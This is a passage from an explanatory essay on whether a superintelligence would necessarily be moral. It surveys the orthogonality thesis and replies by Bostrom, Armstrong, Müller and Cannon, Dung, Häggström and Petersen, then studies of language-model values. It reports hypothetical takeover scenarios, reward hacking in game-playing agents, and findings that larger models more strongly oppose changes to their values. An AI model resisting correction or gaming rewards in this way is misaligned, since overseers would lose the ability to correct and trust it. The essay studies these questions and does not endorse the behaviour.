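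A paperclip maker also needs to prefer simple theories, or it couldn't predict how steel behaves, but it can do so without wanting the world to be beautiful. In the expected-utility formula, priors affect the probabilities, P(o | a), while the utilities, U(o), represent what the agent wants. Geddes finds a sense of beauty in the priors and assumes that the utilities must include it too.

Even if a superintelligence did want beauty, people might not be safe. An AI that cared about beauty above everything else might clear a crowded city to make room for a garden. The superintelligence in Geddes's dialogue says that any truly general intelligence would be friendly and that an unfriendly one "was a chimera", but Geddes gives no argument that such an AI would care about the city's residents.

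He also tries to base universal values on physics. The superintelligence cites the universe's increasing entropy, roughly its disorder, as evidence that the universe is a powerful optimization process. It explains that entropy is a side effect of the creation of beauty, not what the universe is optimizing. Physicists have a simpler explanation. Disordered arrangements vastly outnumber ordered ones, so a system that changes without any aim will usually become more disordered. A shuffled deck of cards almost never comes out sorted, because only one of about 8 × 10^67 possible orders is sorted.

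Even if the universe had a purpose, the fictional Yudkowsky's question about the stone tablet would still apply. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but people who know this still use contraception. The argument from physics therefore gives a mind no reason to adopt any such purpose, so Geddes has to rely on the claim about cognition.

Much of the rest is irrelevant. The superintelligence says that Bayesian reasoning is a special case of analogy, that general intelligence requires consciousness, and that libertarianism was misguided. A paperclip maker would still be possible if all of that were true. The superintelligence also calls goal stability, the problem of keeping an AI's goals the same while it reflects on itself, "utterly trivial". It says the problem is solved by an equation from category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings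 between them. A solution would be just as useful to an AI that wanted to go on making paperclips. The post contains no equations, although the superintelligence says "of course" when asked whether it can supply precise mathematics for all this.

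## Has anyone since made a stronger case that a superintelligence would be moral?

Several people have made a better case than Geddes did, but none has made a convincing one. The best argument is probably the philosopher Steve Petersen's, and he gave it only about a 30% chance of being right.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis eight years after Geddes described his formula. Fox and Shulman had already considered three ways intelligence might make an AI treat people well, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). The AI might do so as a means to its other goals, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They thought these were insufficient, or unlikely unless someone designed the AI that way.

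In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction and planning. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that they are all equally likely or that builders could easily give an AI the goal they want.

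Bostrom argued that this could hold even if moral realism is true and moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. An AI might have another desire strong enough to override that motivation. It might also be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty a mind needs to understand moral facts fully. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, the ability that would make an AI powerful.

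The reply about an overriding desire is the better of the two. A superintelligence is supposed to surpass humans at nearly everything, so if humans can understand moral facts, it is odd to assume a superintelligence couldn't.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, left the debate about moral realism aside in *General Purpose Intelligence* because he saw no way to settle it empirically. He defended the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to their own intelligence. He then asked what someone who denies this thesis has to believe.

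Suppose somebody builds an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, and somebody else connects it to an AI with human-level intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The second AI asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips and carries it out. Together they act as a superintelligent paperclip maker, even if the oracle knows every moral truth. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible must therefore think that nobody could build such an oracle.

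Someone defending Geddes could accept this and say that a real superintelligence would refuse to answer. But Armstrong also pointed out that some builders might not want a moral machine. If they suspected that AIs drift toward morality, they would do everything they could to prevent it. For Geddes to be right, all of them would have to fail, which is hard to believe. Armstrong admitted, though, that he hadn't proved his thesis for the AIs people could actually build.

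### Could an AI question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they say that people who expect a superintelligence to escape human control are instead thinking of general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, and Müller and Cannon ask why a superintelligence couldn't do the same.

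Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Ordinary Go programs aren't dangerous, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous one would have to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so broadly couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find no principled way to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second. They conclude that the usual argument for existential risk from AI is unsound, but not that a superintelligence would have to be moral.

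In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung replied in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the AI might well have such thoughts. Dung accepts that it could be better than any human at working out what it morally ought to do, and that it could revise its goals. But if it only wants paperclips, Dung argues, it normally has no instrumental reason to revise that goal. A short summary of the paper gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so the change would be a bad idea given his present goal.

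The two AIs with the shipments of steel illustrate this. If the paperclip AI adopted the other AI's utility function, it would send its steel to the hospital. But it has to use its current utilities to decide whether to make that change, and by those utilities, keeping its goal is worth 90 and changing it is worth 0.8.

An AI can sometimes have reason to change its own goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a more powerful AI that orders a paperclip maker to start caring about ecosystems instead of paperclips. If the paperclip maker obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of paperclips. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The paperclip maker would rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

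People do seem to change their final goals on reflection, as Müller and Cannon say. Dung suggests that human final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers still feel hungry but act on something they consider more important. His better answer is that humans and AIs may differ, because developers often train AIs by reinforcement learning, in which they choose a reward and the system learns to get more of it. Some systems have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended, and getting better at this didn't lead them to a more sensible goal.

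Müller and Cannon repair part of Geddes's argument from heuristics. They supply the missing reason why a more intelligent mind's extra value judgments should include moral ones, which is that a mind able to think about almost anything can also think about ethics. But they don't show that the mind would be motivated by those moral judgments. They ask whether an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, and they don't rule it out.

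### If there are moral truths

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on LessWrong, tries to derive an AI's motivation to be moral from moral realism. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor, though it couldn't learn these things just by looking at physical objects. The essayist argues that if it can work them out, it can also work out that suffering is bad and that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, and that a fully rational mind would then act on this. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker doesn't show that a superintelligence could be one, in the essayist's view, because people can also imagine a genius who is right about everything except evolution, yet they don't expect a superintelligence to be a creationist. The essayist is about 50% confident in the orthogonality thesis.

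This version avoids one of Geddes's mistakes. Nobody can break the laws of cognition, but a moral realist can say that cruel people are mistaken about a moral truth. However, the comparison with creationism is only about what a superintelligence would believe, and gives no reason to think that it would act on its moral beliefs.

Häggström points out that moral realism and the motivation claim are not enough without a third condition, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truth. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his own reply to Müller and Cannon. In that reply he argued that a paperclip maker would keep its goal, but this assumes that such stable goals are possible, which is part of the dispute.

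Philosophers call belief in the link between moral judgment and motivation "internalism". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

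He also argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't protect anyone. On this view, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Suppose an AI writes excellent ethics papers, says killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist has to deny that the AI sincerely judged killing to be wrong, and can say it used the words without meaning them. Internalism is a theory about what counts as a moral judgment, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular machine will make one.

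A realist might answer that this AI has failed to grasp an important truth and so isn't superintelligent. That answer makes it true by definition that a superintelligence would be moral. A machine that surpassed humans at everything except sincere moral judgment would be just as dangerous, whether or not people called it superintelligent.

Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a moral truth that would be bad for humans, in which a superintelligence discovers that pleasure is the only good. It might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. The LessWrong essayist accepts that if killing people really were the best thing to do, an AI should do it. This position is consistent, but Geddes had promised a friendly superintelligence.

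### Goals that an AI has to learn

Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a mind can't have or learn certain abilities unless it also has particular final goals. Geddes claimed something like this in his 2008 dialogue, but the only value he showed to be necessary for reasoning was a preference for simple explanations. Petersen got further in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016).

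Petersen starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether to count staples, a clip 20 nanometers long, or a clip that will never hold any paper because all the paper has been turned into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its final goal is. That looks impossible, because if the AI changes its goal for a reason, whatever gave it the reason seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything.

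His solution is for the AI to seek coherence. It looks for the version of its goals that best fits everything else it believes and wants, without treating any part as fixed. People do something similar when they work out what they really want from life.

A coherent planner also needs to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. She is hardly one agent with one plan, because she has to work against her future self.

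For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp difference between a future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks there is also no sharp difference between a past self and a predecessor. An AI's predecessors include the humans who designed it, so it would consult their intentions to find out what its own goal is. Their goals aren't sharply separate from other people's either, so it would look for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen says this is plausibly ethical reasoning. In his example, an AI built to make paperclips would try to make useful ones, which requires leaving some people alive to use them.

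This is a real improvement on Geddes, who needed a problem that no mind could solve without caring about someone else's interests. Petersen proposes one, which is working out one's own goal. But an AI could study people's goals without adopting them, just as a historian can learn what a dictator wanted without wanting any of it. The AI might use its designers' wishes to settle what a paperclip is, then ignore their wish to stay alive. The point about copies doesn't help much, because copies of a paperclip maker cooperate when they share its goal, and humans don't share it. Petersen himself mentions another philosopher's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to cause as much suffering as possible.

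He also allows that someone could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy, shape and size. The AI would then have nothing to learn, and people "would still be in serious trouble". His estimate is 30% partly because his argument needs several separate claims to be true. If it needed six independent claims, each 82% likely, the chance that all were true would be about 30%.

Dung discusses a related suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond properly to evidence and to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, removing the moral ability would damage the other, and a superintelligence would be likely, though not certain, to be moral. Dung's reply that understanding isn't motivation is weaker here, because responding properly to someone's pain seems to involve more than knowing about it. But the evidence Dung cites for Railton's view includes the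 cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and an AI need not develop as a human child does.

### Evidence from language models

Language models provide a limited test of whether more capable minds come to share values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge had more similar utilities. Geddes would have expected this similarity, but not all the values were good. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. These numbers may depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues gave five models choices among 50 outcomes in five contexts, such as writing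 a news article or a Reddit post. The overall rankings hardly changed (the average correlation was 0.96), but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

Whether models' values improve with capability depends on how they are measured. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. Making a model ten times larger reduced its distance from average human preferences by about 21%. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate how wrong 116 acts were, and the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the average American's. Ratings also differed between companies' models. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that, among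 nine models, the more capable ones were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving in) but not on moral ones (+0.03).

All these studies compare models with people or with each other, so they can't detect a morality that holds for every possible mind. The models learned from much of the same human writing, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is why their utilities converge. Companies then trained most of them further to give acceptable answers. A better test of Geddes's theory would need capable AIs that had never encountered human moral opinions. If they still came to agree about right and wrong, and acted accordingly, shared text couldn't explain the agreement.
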